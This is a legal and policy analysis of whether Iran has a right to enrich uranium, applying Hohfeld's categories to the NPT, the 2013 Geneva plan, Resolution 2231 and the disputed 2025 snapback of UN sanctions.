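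### Was zero enrichment available?

Defenders of the plan replied that the critics were comparing it with an outcome nobody could obtain. The Security Council had demanded suspension since 2006, yet by 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. In the defenders' view, the choice was between a limited programme and an unlimited one. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that the Geneva agreement deserved support even if the later negotiations failed, because it would have slowed the programme. Sherman told the journalists in Jerusalem that zero enrichment was "not necessarily the only path" to preventing an Iranian weapon.

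Singh thought the six powers had given up too early, just as sanctions were seriously damaging Iran's economy. He wanted Iran to give up enrichment, which he argued it did not need, in exchange for the sanctions relief it did need. Iran's two reported uranium mines could not supply even one 1,000-megawatt reactor, so it would depend on imports whether or not it enriched. He also cited a poll from September 2013 in which only 6% of Iranians named continuing enrichment among their top concerns for the government. But in the same poll, 96% said that keeping the right to advance a nuclear programme was worth enduring sanctions and isolation. Although Iranians apparently worried more about jobs than enrichment, the poll does not show that they were willing to give enrichment up.

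His argument about inspection is stronger. If Iran may enrich, it may also mine and convert uranium and make centrifuges, and inspectors have to check that none of this feeds a secret programme. Under a ban on enrichment, any of these activities would itself be a warning. A ban would therefore be easier to verify than a cap, provided that Iran accepted it and let inspectors in.

Nobody can now test whether more pressure would have made Iran accept zero enrichment. The closest test came after the United States left the 2015 deal in 2018. Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60%, which favours the plan's defenders. Singh could answer that Iran had already seen the six powers abandon zero enrichment once and had reason to wait for them to do it again.

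Both camps also agree that the six powers stopped making an immediate halt to enrichment a condition of a deal, and that in 2015 they agreed the programme would grow after the limits ended. The camps disagree about what "concede" means. The six powers conceded a right if that means ceasing to oppose what somebody does. Zarif would have agreed, since he had told his students that being allowed to enrich mattered more than a formal statement. If conceding a right means accepting an obligation to let Iran enrich in future, the critics have not shown that the powers did so, and Israel's government has not acted as though it believed they had. Although it accused the six powers in 2013 of recognising Iran's enrichment programme, it later bombed the plants, as did the United States.

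## What kind of right was in dispute, and whether the plan could change it

Iranian leaders, American officials and the plan's critics did not always mean the same thing when they argued about a "right" to enrich uranium. A government may be free to do something even though nobody has a duty to let it. A separate question is whether a plan agreed by seven governments could have changed anybody's legal position.

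### Liberty, claim-right and immunity

The American lawyer Wesley Hohfeld complained that judges used "right" for several legal relations and then drew conclusions that only one of them could support. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he separated four such relations and defined each by what it implies for somebody else.

| What one party has | What the other party has | Example |
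|---|---|---|
| A liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") | No claim that the first party refrain | A state breaks no duty to its neighbour by running centrifuges |
| A claim-right | A duty to the first party | A company that has sold a state reactor fuel must deliver it |
| A power | A liability to have its legal position changed | The Security Council can put a member state under a new duty |
| An immunity | No power to change the first party's position | A state whose liberty the Council could not remove would have one |

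He illustrated the first two with a shrimp salad. Its owners tell a man to eat it if he can, but add that "we don't agree not to interfere with you". The man has a liberty to eat the salad, because he wrongs none of them by eating it. But he has no claim-right, because an owner who holds on to the dish so that he can't eat does not wrong him.

Hohfeld showed that Lord Lindley, an English judge, had confused a liberty with a right. Lindley began with a man's liberty to earn his living, called it a right, and concluded that everyone else had a duty not to prevent him. Hohfeld replied that the liberty does not imply the duty, and that whether such a duty should exist is "ultimately a question of justice and policy". It is easy to make the same mistake about enrichment by showing that no rule forbids it, calling it a right, and concluding that other governments have a duty to respect it.

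According to Pino's *The Puzzle of Inalienable Rights* (2024), what lawyers call a right is usually a bundle of these relations. A right to enrich uranium might have at its core a liberty to enrich, along with claims against interference and an immunity against losing that liberty. Iran and the United States could therefore agree on part of the bundle while one affirmed "the right" and the other denied it.

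### Enriching to 3.67% under inspection

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state enriches uranium to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal, and IAEA inspectors account for all of it. Iran would say the state is exercising a right, and the United States would say no such right exists. But both accept that the state is not violating the NPT.

Mark Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for 30 years until 2025, writes in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026) that the treaty generally permits enrichment that is not for making weapons. He says American diplomats told other governments this during the negotiations, and he considers their statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the text together. He also thinks Article IV recognises a right that states already had as sovereigns, much as Iran maintains.

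In November 2013, the senior American official said that no country had a right to enrich, because a right would stop others from limiting or questioning the programme. The official was denying a claim-right, whereas Iran's best legal argument, that no rule forbids enrichment, establishes only a liberty. So on enrichment under inspection, the two governments mostly used the word "right" to mean two different things.

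They do disagree about a state that has broken the rules. Goodman writes that governments may presume that safeguarded work is peaceful, but not after a state has diverted material or worked in secret. The United States concluded that Iran had meant its undeclared programme to produce weapons. The dispute is mainly about what Iran intended, so no definition of "right" will settle it.

Iran also argues that attacks on its plants violate its rights under the NPT, but it can object to the bombing without proving a right to enrich. The UN Charter prohibits armed attacks on any state, whether or not the target is a nuclear plant, unless an exception such as self-defence applies. The United States therefore can't justify the bombing merely by denying that Iran has a right to enrich.

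### Refusing to sell centrifuges

The state now tries to buy centrifuges abroad, and the supplier's government refuses to license the sale. A liberty to enrich does not help the state here, because it needs a claim-right with a matching duty on the supplier. Iran and the United States do conflict on this point, since Iran has argued on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement that unilateral export controls violate the NPT.

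The buyer would rely on Article IV's second paragraph, which creates a duty to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear technology. An analysis published by the Arms Control Association calls "facilitate" far weaker than "shall", and "fullest possible" very ambiguous. Goodman nevertheless finds two obligations there: all parties must facilitate the exchange, and those in a position to do so must help develop peaceful uses, with regard for the needs of developing countries. A supplier that refused all nuclear cooperation with a compliant country might well break these obligations, but it could refuse centrifuges and still offer reactors, fuel or medical isotopes.

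The drafting history favours the supplier. Goodman writes that several countries proposed amendments spelling out rights to fuel-cycle technology and duties to supply fuel, and that the negotiators did not adopt them. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law article on the phrase "peaceful purpose", likewise maintains that the drafters knew about enrichment and deliberately left the word out of Article IV. The negotiators in Geneva were arguing over that omission 45 years later.

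Zhang Xinjun, an international lawyer at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has studied how states later interpreted that silence. His doctoral thesis, *"Inalienable Right" of Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2004), showed that the negotiators recognised that the wording was vague and contradictory and struggled over whether to clarify it. They deliberately chose what he calls a dynamic obligation, whose content would depend on what states did afterwards. The United States had contributed to the vagueness by promoting peaceful nuclear energy while trying to keep enrichment technology restricted.

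In the 1970s the main supplier countries drew up export guidelines that were not legally binding, and lawyers disagreed about whether the guidelines violated the "inalienable right". Zhang concluded that the parties to the NPT had agreed on the point by 1995. That year they extended the treaty indefinitely, although many non-nuclear-weapon states were dissatisfied, and the suppliers made their controls more transparent. He developed this work into a book, published in English in 2024. According to the publisher's summary, it examines how "subsequent practice plays a role in the interpretation" of the right (Zhang).

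Zhang's inference from 1995 is too favourable to the suppliers. A government may keep a treaty it values while objecting to how others apply it, and developing countries kept objecting. According to Maletta (2025), they have criticised export controls as an infringement of their rights in debates on three consecutive General Assembly resolutions. But a supplier does not need Zhang's argument, because it is at liberty to keep its centrifuges unless the buyer can point to a duty to sell them.

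This conflict mattered less in Geneva than it does at NPT conferences, because Iran was already building its own centrifuges. The 2013 plan envisaged a final agreement that would help Iran acquire modern reactors and fuel, but it did not promise Iran any enrichment equipment.

### An order from the Security Council

If the Council orders the state to stop enriching, a liberty is again not enough, because the order replaces it with a duty. The state can lawfully continue only if it has an immunity from such orders or if the order is invalid. Iran's defenders argue that the word "inalienable" establishes this immunity.

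Pino explains that, strictly speaking, a right is inalienable if its holder cannot give it up. He distinguishes having a right from exercising it. Someone with an inalienable right to privacy may still publish a memoir, and keeps the right while choosing not to exercise it. He argues that if people had to exercise a right on every occasion, it would be a set of duties.

This distinction answers one argument against Iran. The Just Security essay *Iran's Right to Enrichment*, published after the Geneva agreement, argued that Iran had undercut its own position by agreeing not to enrich above 5%, because if it could bargain over limits, it could presumably bargain enrichment away altogether. On Pino's account, Iran had only agreed not to use part of the right for six months, and it could have stopped every centrifuge for that time without losing the right.

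The distinction is much less useful against the Security Council. Pino notes that a third party with the necessary power can also end a right, which he treats as separate from the question of inalienability. He is writing about legal rights in general, not the NPT, but by the same reasoning the Council might be able to override Iran's right even though Iran cannot give it away.

Joyner argued for an immunity on other grounds in the weeks around the Geneva talks. He thought the right was a fundamental right of states because some 190 states recognised it. In his view, fundamental rights impose duties on states and international organisations, and these duties are *jus cogens*, the small class of rules that no agreement can set aside. He concluded that Resolution 1696 was void insofar as it required Iran to stop enriching (Arms Control Law (2013)). The usual reply is that Article 103 ranks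 Charter obligations above those under other treaties. Joyner rejected it because Article IV gives Iran a right and not an obligation.

The Just Security essay replied that rights and obligations go together. If Iran had a right to enrich, other parties would have an obligation to respect it, and Article 103 would override that obligation. This argument works against a claim-right but not against a liberty, which puts no obligation on anybody. But the Council does not need Article 103 to restrict a liberty. No treaty obliges Iran to enrich, so Iran can obey the Council without breaching another treaty obligation, and Article 25, which requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, is enough to bind it.

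Joyner's argument therefore depends on enrichment having *jus cogens* protection, and the evidence for that is thin. The 190 states recognised a right to nuclear energy but disagree about whether it includes enrichment. While negotiating the 1928 pact that renounced war, the United States told other governments that self-defence was "inherent in every sovereign state" and needed no specific mention. The Just Security essay likens Iran's position to this one, and Zarif similarly remarked that the right to enrich needed no recognition. But Article 51 of the Charter protects even the inherent right of self-defence only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, so it would be odd if a right to enrich had stronger protection.

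Iran could also argue, without relying on the NPT, that the Council's orders were invalid. Article 39 of the Charter requires the Council to determine that there is a threat to the peace before it uses its enforcement powers. In the comments on *Why Is the New Agreement Between P5+1 and Iran Not Void?* (2013), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, one reader argued that the Council had never expressly made that finding about Iran because Russia and China would not agree to it. Another replied that the Council had necessarily made the finding by invoking those powers. If the objection succeeded, even a mere liberty would be enough for Iran, because the orders would not bind it. But no court has settled the point, and Council members repeated the orders for years.

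Most specialists who discussed the matter in 2013 sided with the Council. Just Security's *Expert Opinion on Iran’s “Right” to Enrich Uranium* quotes several, including Michael Glennon, a law professor who thought challenging the UN's actions would be "diplomatic suicide". Larry Johnson, a former senior UN legal official, wrote that the Council had imposed the suspension "over and above" Iran's obligations under the NPT and its safeguards agreement. His words support the Council's power but also imply that the NPT had not already required Iran to stop enriching.

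Wendy Sherman drew the opposite conclusion. In a statement quoted by Beeman, a critic of American policy, she said that the Council had suspended Iran's enrichment, not its "right to enrichment", and that the United States therefore did not believe anyone had an inherent right to enrich. This doesn't follow, because an order to suspend enrichment doesn't show whether such a right exists.

### A political commitment that nobody signed

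If the NPT gave Iran a liberty to enrich uranium and the Security Council had taken it away, the 2013 plan could have improved Iran's legal position only by creating new obligations, changing the meaning of the NPT, or preventing the other governments from later denying the right.

The plan was almost certainly not a treaty. Duncan Hollis, an American law professor, explained why on the day of the agreement in Opinio Juris' *The New Iran Deal Doesn’t Look Legally Binding. Does it Matter?* (2013). The plan uses "would" for the measures the parties undertake, where a treaty would normally use "shall". The parties also called the measures voluntary, did not sign the document, and left out the final clauses on how a treaty enters into force. Such commitments can still be important. Opinio Juris' *Dealing with Iran* (2015) puts the plan in the same class as the Helsinki Accords, the 1975 agreement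 on European security, and explains that states keep such commitments because they have promised to, not because the law requires it.

One reader objected to Hollis that the parties' intentions matter more than their verbs, and that some provisions do use "will", including the promise to treat Iran like any other non-nuclear-weapon state. But Hollis had noted that although the United States often uses "will" to express a legal commitment, Britain and several other countries insist that it signals a political one. Zarif and Araghchi also both said that the plan was not legally binding, which suggests that the parties did not intend a treaty.

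Hollis thought this helped every government involved, because each could adjust or withdraw its measures quickly. President Obama could also conclude the agreement without asking Congress to approve it. The drawback was less credibility, so Hollis expected the final agreement to take a legal form. But Joyner wrote in Arms Control Law's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Regarding Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2015) that the 2015 deal was not a treaty either. He later added that the Security Council's endorsement had not made it one (Arms Control Law).

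The plan also seemed to conflict with the Council's orders. Kevin Jon Heller, another law professor, asked in the Opinio Juris post why it was not void from the start, given that Resolution 1737 required Iran to suspend all enrichment and the plan let it continue to 5%. He observed that the five permanent members had written those orders, but that the Council had ten other members. Marko Milanovic replied that Article 103 suspends a conflicting agreement for as long as the conflict lasts rather than making it void, so the Council needed to "bless" the deal. Joyner thought that an American government lawyer would deny any direct conflict, on the ground that the plan only recorded what each side would do in return for the other's measures.

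That defence may justify the plan, but it does not release Iran from its duty to suspend enrichment. Hohfeld pointed out that legal relations hold between particular parties. A man who promises one neighbour never to eat his own salad still owes nobody else a duty not to eat it. Similarly, the six powers could agree among themselves not to press Iran to stop, but Iran owed its duty under the Charter, and the seven governments could not cancel a decision of the Security Council. Until the Council acted, enriching to 5% under the plan was politically acceptable to the six powers but still contrary to the Council's orders.

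### Could seven governments reinterpret the NPT?

The plan was not a treaty, but it might still help to interpret one. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rule of interpretation, which Sorel and Boré Eveno (2017) discuss in *Art.31 1969 Vienna Convention*. Readers start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3), they must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation, and any later practice in applying it that establishes such an agreement.

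Iran could argue that in 2013 it agreed with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and Germany on how Article IV applies to a non-nuclear-weapon state that enriches uranium. This argument does not fail just because the plan was not binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, concluded in 2018 that an interpretive agreement need not be legally binding. But the parties must share an understanding of the treaty, know that they share it, and accept it.

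The argument fails because the agreement has to be between the parties to the treaty. There are about 190 of them, and seven can't decide for the rest what Article IV means. The seven also didn't share an understanding. The negotiators chose their wording because Iran and the United States disagreed about the right, and the Just Security essay observes that the plan "merely paraphrases and reiterates Article IV". Each side reads that paraphrase in its own way, so it doesn't settle which reading is correct.

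Documents from the NPT's review conferences are better candidates, because all the parties can take part. According to Sokolski (2010), in *The Untapped Potential of the NPT*, the final declaration of May 2010 ruled out any reinterpretation of Article IV that would "limit" the right to nuclear energy. This and the promise to respect each country's fuel-cycle policies are Iran's strongest evidence that other states have some duty of restraint, but neither defines the right as including enrichment. Goodman, who took part in every review cycle from 1995 until he retired, thinks the parties can reach consensus only on text that quotes or refers to the treaty without elaborating on it. At the 2026 conference China's delegate called peaceful use an "inalienable right" (Shen 2026, *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People’s Republic of China*), a phrase an American could also accept as long as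 the question of whether it covered enrichment was left open.

Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have enriched uranium under safeguards, and the treaty's parties have not treated this in itself as a breach. That is good evidence that the parties agree on a liberty to enrich. They have shown no similar agreement on a claim-right. Suppliers have restricted enrichment technology for half a century, and developing countries have protested the restrictions.

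Zhang's theory is more permissive. He thinks that where drafters knowingly left an obligation open, later practice helps to make the law as well as revealing what the treaty means. He admits that this erases the line between interpreting a treaty and amending it. He also requires something beyond the states' consent, since otherwise lawyers would be using practice to prove an agreement that only the practice had created. Even on this theory, the 2013 plan would be one episode in a long and divided record. The United States accepted an enrichment programme in 2013 and demanded zero enrichment in 2025, but at no point in that record did it accept a right to enrich.

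### Silence, protest and reliance

Under the doctrine of acquiescence, a state's silence may count as consent to another state's claim against it if the circumstances call for a protest. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted a map placing the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, largely because Thai officials had received the map in 1908 and raised no objection for decades.

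Iran could have made a similar argument if the United States had not objected to Rouhani's and Zarif's statements. But Kerry denied the same day that any such right existed, as Davenport recorded, and American officials had already denied it before the agreement. These were clear protests, so the argument from acquiescence fails against the United States.

The argument from silence also fails against the other governments. Lavrov said that the plan recognised the right, subject to IAEA control, but he could speak only for Russia. To treat another government's silence that weekend as acceptance, Iran would have to show that the situation required a response. That would be difficult because Rouhani himself had apparently invited others to interpret the plan for themselves.

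The related doctrine of estoppel can prevent a state from going back on a clear statement after another state has relied on it to its own detriment. Iran did rely on the plan, most obviously by diluting uranium it had enriched to nearly 20%. But the phrase "a mutually defined enrichment programme" did not clearly state that Iran had a right, and the parties had agreed that nothing about the final settlement was agreed until everything was. The strongest estoppel argument might be one against Iran. One reader of Hollis's post suggested that other states could rely on Iran's reaffirmation in the plan that it would never seek nuclear weapons, though Article II of the NPT already bound Iran not to make them.

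By the same reasoning, the American reading did little to weaken Iran's legal claim. Joyner told a reader of Arms Control Law that in Zarif's place he would not have accepted "mutually defined", because it seemed to give the six powers a veto. But the legal risk was small. The plan wasn't binding, and Iran asserted its right on the day it accepted the wording, so nobody could reasonably interpret its agreement as giving up that right.

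### Which claims survive

Iran is right that the NPT does not forbid states to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, and that it did not give up this liberty by accepting the plan. Iran is wrong to claim that the plan gave the liberty new legal recognition binding on the United States. Its broader claims, that suppliers must sell enrichment technology and that the Security Council could not order a suspension, are also weak. It is less certain whether other states must show some restraint towards a compliant country's fuel-cycle policy, and the 2010 NPT Review Conference text helps Iran's case on this point.

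The American reading of the plan remains almost entirely defensible, whatever Article IV means. The statement that no country has a right to enrich is correct only if "right" means a claim-right to technology or an immunity from the Security Council. If the statement means that a compliant state needs foreign permission to enrich, nothing in the NPT supports it. Whether Iran had lost the liberty to enrich through its own breaches remains disputed, because that depends on its intentions and on how long a breach of safeguards should count against a state.

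The critics are right that the Security Council's orders still prohibited enrichment when the six powers agreed to let it continue, and that this was a large political concession. But the concession did not create a legal right, because tolerating an activity under a non-binding plan is not a promise to tolerate it forever. The liberty that Iran claimed under the NPT could have practical legal effect again only if the Council withdrew its orders.

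## What Resolution 2231 ended, and what was restored in 2025

Iran enriched uranium with the six powers' consent from January 2014, when the 2013 plan took effect, until January 2016. The Security Council's orders to suspend enrichment remained binding throughout, and the six powers had no authority to cancel them, but they did not ask the Council to enforce them. The 2013 plan had also ruled out new nuclear-related Council sanctions during the first step. The Council's ten elected members could object, but any of the five permanent members, all of which were among the six powers, could veto a resolution they proposed.

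The existing sanctions stayed in force. On 9 June 2015, five weeks before the negotiators concluded the 2015 deal, the Council adopted Resolution 2224, which extended the mandate of the experts who monitored them.

The overlap became harder to explain on 20 July 2015, when the Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Until then, the six powers had tolerated enrichment that the Council prohibited. For the next six months, the Council itself supported a deal that provided for enrichment in Iran, while its order to stop enriching remained in force.

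The drafters addressed part of the problem in paragraph 21, which exempted three kinds of help to Iran from the old sanctions: taking its surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium, redesigning the Arak reactor, and converting two cascades at Fordow to produce stable (non-radioactive) isotopes. Without these exemptions, a government could have broken the sanctions by helping Iran carry out the deal. But no paragraph expressly allowed Iran to keep enriching in the meantime. Paragraph 23 let the Council's sanctions committee approve other "transfers and activities" case by case, and a lawyer might have stretched those words to cover enrichment. The resolution's full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

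Both governments could tolerate the delay. The United States kept the orders in place until inspectors confirmed that Iran had met its commitments. Iran had long called the orders illegal, so it did not think it was breaking a valid rule.

### How the demands ended

Under paragraph 7, the earlier resolutions would end when the Council received an IAEA report that Iran had taken the nuclear steps listed in the deal. The agency confirmed this on 16 January 2016. All provisions of the six earlier resolutions and Resolution 2224 ended that day, according to a UN report reproduced by Iran Watch, a website that collects documents on Iran's weapons programmes. Temporary restrictions on arms, missiles and nuclear trade replaced them.

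The Council did not vote again in January 2016. The American law professor Jean Galbraith calls this kind of arrangement a "trigger termination", in which the Council decides in advance that an act by somebody else will end a resolution (Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). Ordinarily, any permanent member can keep sanctions in place by vetoing a resolution to lift them. Paragraph 7 removed that possibility, so Iran did not have to worry that a later American government would block the termination after Iran had dismantled its equipment.

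Under paragraph 8, all provisions of Resolution 2231 would expire ten years after the deal's "adoption day", on 18 October 2025. The earlier resolutions would then no longer apply, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. Under paragraph 9, none of this would happen if snapback had already restored the earlier resolutions' provisions.

### How snapback works

Paragraphs 11 and 12 set out how to restore the old resolutions. The process starts when a "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of something it "believes" to be significant non-performance of the deal. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the old provisions terminated. If no member has submitted such a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one. If the Council does not adopt it, the provisions of all six earlier resolutions apply again from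 midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The notifying state can stop the process by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

A permanent member that wants the old resolutions back can restore them by vetoing the draft, and no other member can use a veto to stop their return. Just Security explains that the six powers wanted this because, under the normal rules, a permanent member could have vetoed new sanctions after an Iranian violation. President Obama cited this design when he defended the deal at home in August 2015, saying that "America can trigger snapback on our own". His successor left the deal less than three years later.

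Paragraph 12 restores "all of the provisions" of the earlier resolutions, so snapback brings back the order to Iran to suspend enrichment as well as the sanctions people usually associate with it. That order matters more to the dispute over a right to enrich than the frozen assets and travel bans do.

### The right in the 2015 deal

The wording on Iran's rights changed less between 2013 and 2015 than the wording on enrichment. The 2015 quotations come from E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015). "E3/EU+3" means the six powers and the European Union.

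| Subject | 2013 plan | 2015 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Iran would "fully enjoy its right" under "the relevant articles of the NPT", in conformity with its obligations | Almost the same words, with "in line with" its obligations |
| Enrichment | "a mutually defined enrichment programme" | "initial mutually determined limitations", followed by growth of Iran's programme, "including its enrichment activities" |
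| Equal treatment with other non-nuclear-weapon states | After Iran has carried out the final agreement for its full duration | On "successful implementation" of the deal |
| The Council's resolutions | The parties would be "addressing" them | The Council "will terminate all provisions" of them |

In 2013 the negotiators agreed that both sides would define the programme. In 2015 they applied "mutually determined" to the limits, and described the enrichment activities as Iran's own. That wording helps Iran, because a country can accept limits on something that already belongs to it. The Americans could not have signed a text that said "Iran's enrichment programme" in 2013, when the two sides had not agreed on its size. By July 2015 they had agreed on the number of centrifuges, the level of enrichment and the stockpile, so the Americans gave up less by calling the activities Iran's.

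The drafters still kept the right apart from enrichment. The preamble refers to a right to nuclear energy, while the enrichment activities appear in the preface and in the paragraphs on practical measures, which the deal calls voluntary. The preface is also ambiguous, to a lesser degree, about whether the parties agreed that enrichment would grow. Its passage on a future commercial programme begins "Iran envisions", and the next paragraph begins with what the other parties "envision", so an American lawyer could treat the growth of enrichment as Iran's expectation rather than a shared promise. That reading would be hard to defend, because the first practical paragraph, which is not presented as anybody's vision, also provides for a "gradual evolution" to the next stage of enrichment.

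The Security Council was more cautious than the negotiators. In the preamble to Resolution 2231, it recalled the right of NPT parties to nuclear energy "in conformity with articles I and II". This is the condition in Article IV of the treaty, and it does not mention inspections. Outside its annexes, the resolution does not use the word "enrichment". The Council ended its demands that Iran stop enriching by listing the numbers of the resolutions that contained them.

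### The clause against precedents

Under paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the deal's provisions are only for carrying it out between Iran and the other participants, and "should not be considered as setting precedents" for any other state, for principles of international law, or for rights and obligations under the NPT. The deal's preamble has a nearly identical clause.

The clause prevents Iran from using the enrichment that the deal allowed as evidence of what Article IV means. It also prevents the United States from using Iran's acceptance of a 3.67% cap as evidence that the NPT permits other governments to impose one. In this respect it resembles a "without prejudice" clause more than constructive ambiguity.

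The clause covers the provisions of the deal, but not the Council's own decision to end the suspension demands. This gap favours Iran, which can still cite that decision, so the meaning of termination is important.

If the Europeans are right that snapback restored the old resolutions in autumn 2025, the no-precedent clause in paragraph 27 remains in force under paragraph 24. If Iran is right that it did not, the clause expired under paragraph 8 with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Iran would gain little from the lapse, since a deal that set no precedent while it was in force does not start to set one afterwards.

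### What termination meant

Iran's ambassador, Gholamali Khoshroo, told the Council on the day of adoption that it was ending resolutions that had "unjustifiably" imposed sanctions on Iran for trying to exercise its rights. The text gives little support for the further reading that the termination admitted the demands had been unlawful all along. If the old orders had been void, paragraph 12 could not have brought them back, and states would not have needed exemptions from them in the meantime. Paragraph 29 is even harder to reconcile with an admission, because in it the Council asks states to make sure that Iran and its companies cannot bring claims over contracts that the sanctions had blocked. Iran could reply that the permanent members would never have voted to confess a mistake, which is true, but that only explains why there is no evidence of an admission.

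Another possibility is that the Council recognised a right to enrich. All 15 members voted to endorse a deal under which Iran would enrich for years, and in paragraph 2 of the resolution they called on every UN member not to undermine the deal. New Zealand's foreign minister, Murray McCully, who chaired the meeting, said the resolution gave the deal "international legal force". Nigeria's delegate thought the deal clearly affirmed the right of states to peaceful nuclear energy.

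This argument is stronger than the one from an admission, because for a time the Council asked other governments to respect an arrangement that included enrichment. But that request protected only the deal, not an Iranian programme outside its limits. Nigeria's delegate did not mention enrichment. The preamble's reference to a right is also weak evidence, since the Council had recalled a similar right in Resolution 1803 while ordering Iran to stop enriching.

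On the reading that best fits the text, the Council simply withdrew a prohibition, without admitting that it had been illegal or giving Iran a claim on other governments. If the NPT leaves states at liberty to enrich under safeguards, Iran regained that liberty in January 2016, within the limits it had accepted in the deal. Paragraph 12 made it possible for the Council's orders to take that liberty away again.

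Both governments could accept this result without agreeing on whether Iran had a right to enrich. Iran could tell its public that an unjust obstacle was gone and that its right had never changed. The US government could say that Iran was enriching within limits the United States had negotiated, and that it could restore the prohibition if Iran violated them.

### The notice of 28 August 2025

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to reduce its own compliance. France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council of significant non-performance on 28 August 2025. *Iran* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, summarises their letter. The three governments cited a stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit, and several hundred unaccounted-for kilograms enriched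 up to 60%. They also objected to Iran's thousands of advanced centrifuges and the loss of monitoring. They wanted the process to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency.

The Europeans had offered to extend Resolution 2231 for a while if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to restart cooperation. The Europeans thought the agreement was not enough because it had no timetable for access to the bombed sites, according to Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested that he and France had made progress on a compromise, but that France could not get American approval for it.

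South Korea, as president of the Council, introduced the required draft, under which the old provisions would "remain terminated". On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft needed nine votes to pass, so no veto was needed to block it. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution to 18 April 2026, and lost by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council fails to adopt resolution extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025).

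The 30 days ended at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, or midnight GMT at the start of 28 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). This is why accounts of the restoration give two dates.

Iran, Russia and China had rejected the notice in a joint letter on the day the Europeans sent it. Iran's foreign ministry repeated the objection on 18 October in a statement that Iran Watch reprinted as *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025). The ministry said that six of the 15 members had not supported the Europeans and that the Council had adopted no decision to restore the old resolutions. Both points are correct, but under paragraph 12 the old provisions return unless the Council votes to keep them terminated, so a divided Council makes restoration more likely. Iran therefore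 has to show that the notice was invalid.

### Was the notice valid?

The European case rests mainly on the text of the resolution. Paragraph 11 requires a notice from a participant state that believes there has been significant non-performance, and the three governments had never left the deal. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedures, and paragraph 11 does not make using them a condition for giving notice. The three governments could also point out that Iran had stopped implementing its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021.

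Iran, Russia and China argue that the Europeans had to complete those procedures first. Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a complaint goes to a Joint Commission of all the participants for 15 days and can then go to their foreign ministers for another 15. A three-member advisory board can also give an opinion, which the commission has up to five days to consider. Only then may the complaining state notify the Council. Russia set out the argument in an official note circulated with *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (Polyanskiy, 2025). Russia treats the deal and the resolution as one instrument because the Council endorsed the deal and attached it as an annex. On that reading, paragraph 11 of the resolution includes the conditions in paragraph 36 of the deal.

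The three governments had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it. The later steps never took place, according to *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026), a legal analysis that sets out both cases. Sedehi also notes that the Europeans had used the same argument against Iran when they said it could not reduce its commitments without first exhausting the procedure.

Iran can find further support in an American memorandum about the first Trump administration's attempt to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after the United States left the deal. In *What You Should Know about “Snapback”*, the former American ambassadors Pickering and Luers (2020) argued that the attempt was unlawful, partly because the United States had not exhausted the dispute procedure. They read "encourages" in paragraph 10 as urging states to resolve their disputes, on the assumption that the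 procedure was mandatory in any case. Larry Johnson, the former UN legal official who had defended the Council's power to order a suspension, endorsed their conclusions.

The argument from exhaustion is the strongest against the notice, but it has two weaknesses. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, a notice must describe the "good-faith efforts" that the complaining state has made to exhaust the procedure. A state can make such efforts without completing every step, especially if the other side does not cooperate. Russia also takes the argument too far. In its note, Russia maintains that the procedure had gaps (for example, nobody had agreed whether the 15 days were calendar days or working days), that the participants had to fix them by consensus, and that nobody could start the procedure until they did. On that reading, Russia, China and Iran could have blocked snapback forever by withholding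 their consent, although the six powers had designed it so that nobody could block it.

### Could states in breach invoke it?

In its note, Russia also accuses the Europeans of breaking the deal themselves. They had complied with American sanctions after 2018, which deprived Iran of much of the trade it had been promised, and in October 2023 they declined to lift restrictions that were due to end. Iran, Russia and China cite the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on South Africa's rule in Namibia. The court held that "a party which disowns or does not fulfil its own obligations" cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship.

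The Europeans kept the 2023 restrictions because of Iran's violations, so each side presents its breach as a response to the other's. The order of events favours Iran, which complied for a year after the American withdrawal before it began to exceed the limits. Iran had also warned in paragraph 26 of the deal that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing "in whole or in part". But the paragraph only records that Iran "has stated" this. The other parties did not agree that Iran would be entitled to stop, let alone to enrich to 60%.

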